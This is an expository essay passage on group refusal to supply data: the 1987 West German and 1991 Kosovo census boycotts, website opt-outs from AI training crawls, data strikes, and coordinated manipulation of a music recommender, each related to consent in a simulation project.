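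The government passed a new census law in 1985 and held the census in May 1987. By then about 1,000 groups and the Greens, who had just won 8.3% of the vote in a national election, were calling for a boycott. In a trial census in Stuttgart the year before, about 40% of people had refused to cooperate fully, according to the Los Angeles Times' *West Germany Can’t Count on Citizenry at Census Time*.

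The boycotters disagreed about tactics. Some wanted to collect blank forms as proof that the census had failed. Others recommended a "soft boycott", which meant answering late, incompletely or falsely until the data were useless. Petra Kelly, a leading Green, asked her local census office to answer 125 questions before she would decide whether to fill in the form. Many of these people had principled objections, but the soft boycott was meant to spoil the results rather than to move any particular figure up or down.

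The authorities responded with fines, police raids (at least 150 in one state) and bans on information stands. By the autumn, most boycotters had given in and completed the form in some way. Police had also entered boycotters in a national database. The federal privacy commissioner later examined a police file of 21,000 names and concluded that about three-quarters of them should not have been there.

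### How many people refused?

West Germany's federal government told parliament in February 1988 that census participation was over 98% (Bundesregierung, 1988). Well under 1% of forms were still missing in four states, compared with 3% to 9% in the city-states, such as Hamburg. Just before the census, about 2% of people polled had said they would refuse.

Opponents gave a count instead of a percentage. *Volkszählung 1987* (1988), published by the civil liberties organization Humanistische Union, says that more than a million people had still not returned their forms. West Germany had just over 60 million people, so 2% would be about 1.2 million. The two sides seem to have roughly agreed on the number of missing forms but disagreed about whether it was large.

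They disagreed more seriously about the forms that people did return. *Volkszählung und »innere Sicherheit«* (1988), also from Humanistische Union, cites reports that in the larger cities of one state, 40% to 60% of the forms returned by post contained mistakes or omissions. The government replied that many of these were trivial, such as a missing marital status for a child, and that it had found no sign of deliberate false answers on any significant scale. An open letter to the boycotters put opposition at well over 10%, but that figure included people who had resisted in many different ways. Nobody could settle the matter from the forms alone, because a careless mistake can look like a deliberate one.

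Once officials had confirmed that a person existed and had exhausted their means of enforcement, the law let them copy a few facts about that person from the population register. They had needed to do this for far fewer than 1% of the forms processed by early 1988, and some of those were for people who were away for a long time rather than refusing. City officials had a financial reason to count everyone, since they expected to lose 3,000 marks in federal funding for each person they missed.

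The 1987 boycott failed to stop the census. By spring 1988, most cities reported that fewer than 1% of people were still refusing. At that rate, refusal could not have changed any national percentage by more than about a point, so the boycott probably had little effect on the main results, though false answers may have done more damage. Some of its leaders still thought it worthwhile because it had made people more aware of privacy.

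A simulation project could not copy this approach without giving up on consent. The register also contained only basic facts about people, not their opinions. England's health service, by contrast, leaves a gap in its research data when patients opt out.

### When almost a whole people refuses

Albanians were the majority in Kosovo, but most of them boycotted the Yugoslav census of 1991. The boycott was part of a wider refusal to cooperate with Serbian institutions after Serbia had taken away most of the province's autonomy. Census takers counted only about 359,000 people there, of whom about 9,000, or 2.5%, were Albanian.

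Yugoslav statisticians rejected that figure and used earlier censuses to estimate that Kosovo had almost two million people, about 82% of them Albanian. Without this correction, the census would have understated the Albanian share by almost 80 percentage points because of refusals. Critics still dispute the estimate, some calling it too low and others too high, but nobody could seriously use the raw count to describe Kosovo.

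The boycott thus discredited the census more than it changed the accepted view of the population. This suited the Albanians' aim of rejecting the state's authority. If they had wanted to influence the official figures, refusing would have been a poor strategy, because a low count could only have made them look less numerous.

The correction was possible because earlier censuses had recorded people's ethnicity, which rarely changes. A simulation project might likewise estimate how many people from a group were missing, but not what their extrapolated values would be.

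### Withholding data from AI

People can also refuse to supply the data that AI systems learn from. In a data strike, people organize to pressure a technology company by withholding or deleting data. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated strikes against film recommendation systems and concluded that they could be effective, though organizers would face difficult trade-offs.

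A strike may hurt people who resemble the strikers. A recommendation system learns what horror fans like from their ratings. If many of them stop rating films, recommendations should get worse for the remaining horror fans, while people who only watch comedies may notice no change. Similarly, a simulation project that used the people who consented to predict other people's values would become less accurate about any group whose members mostly refused.

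The largest withdrawal so far has come from websites. Many publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated programs, called crawlers, may copy. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, audited 14,000 web domains that supply text for training AI. Within a year, website owners had placed full restrictions on at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and on at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the collection.

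A crawler can ignore robots.txt, so a restriction of this kind is only a request unless somebody enforces it. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. As in the medical trials, this switch from an opt-out rule to an opt-in one will probably affect how many website owners are missing from the data.

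Refusal on this scale seems to have done little harm to AI systems' general knowledge. For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Dongyang Fan and colleagues trained language models with and without text from websites that had opted out. Respecting the opt-outs as they stood in January 2025 caused almost no loss of general knowledge. But when the researchers left out major publishers, the models did worse in specialized fields such as biomedical research. A model can learn general facts from many other websites, but specialized knowledge may have only a few sources.

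These experiments measured what the models knew, not whose opinions they had learned. If a website withdraws, other sites can still supply facts such as the boiling point of water, but they can't supply the views of the withdrawn site's writers. Opt-outs that barely affect a model's knowledge could therefore change the mix of values in its training data. Website owners also have many reasons for refusing, including copyright and the hope of being paid, so their choices are weak evidence of how individuals would respond to a request to simulate them.

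Refusing can help a group as a whole without being worthwhile for each member. Some drivers for the delivery company DoorDash agreed to decline low-paying orders, because the company then offers each order to other drivers for slightly more. In *Decline Now*, published in 2025, Dorothee Sigg, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner modelled this campaign. In their model, drivers always gained on average, but participants benefited only if there weren't too many spare drivers. Otherwise they lost orders to drivers who had not joined. People boycotting a simulation project together would similarly be tempted to consent in secret.

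People who want to change what an AI system does may get further by supplying data than by withholding it. In 2024, Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner simulated a music recommendation system in which fans added a chosen song at carefully selected places in their playlists. Even when they controlled less than 0.01% of the training data, the system could recommend the song up to 40 times as often as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. A simple average of accurate simulations would be much harder to influence, because a group making up 0.01% of participants could change the share of people holding a value by only about 0.01 percentage points, whether its members consented or refused.
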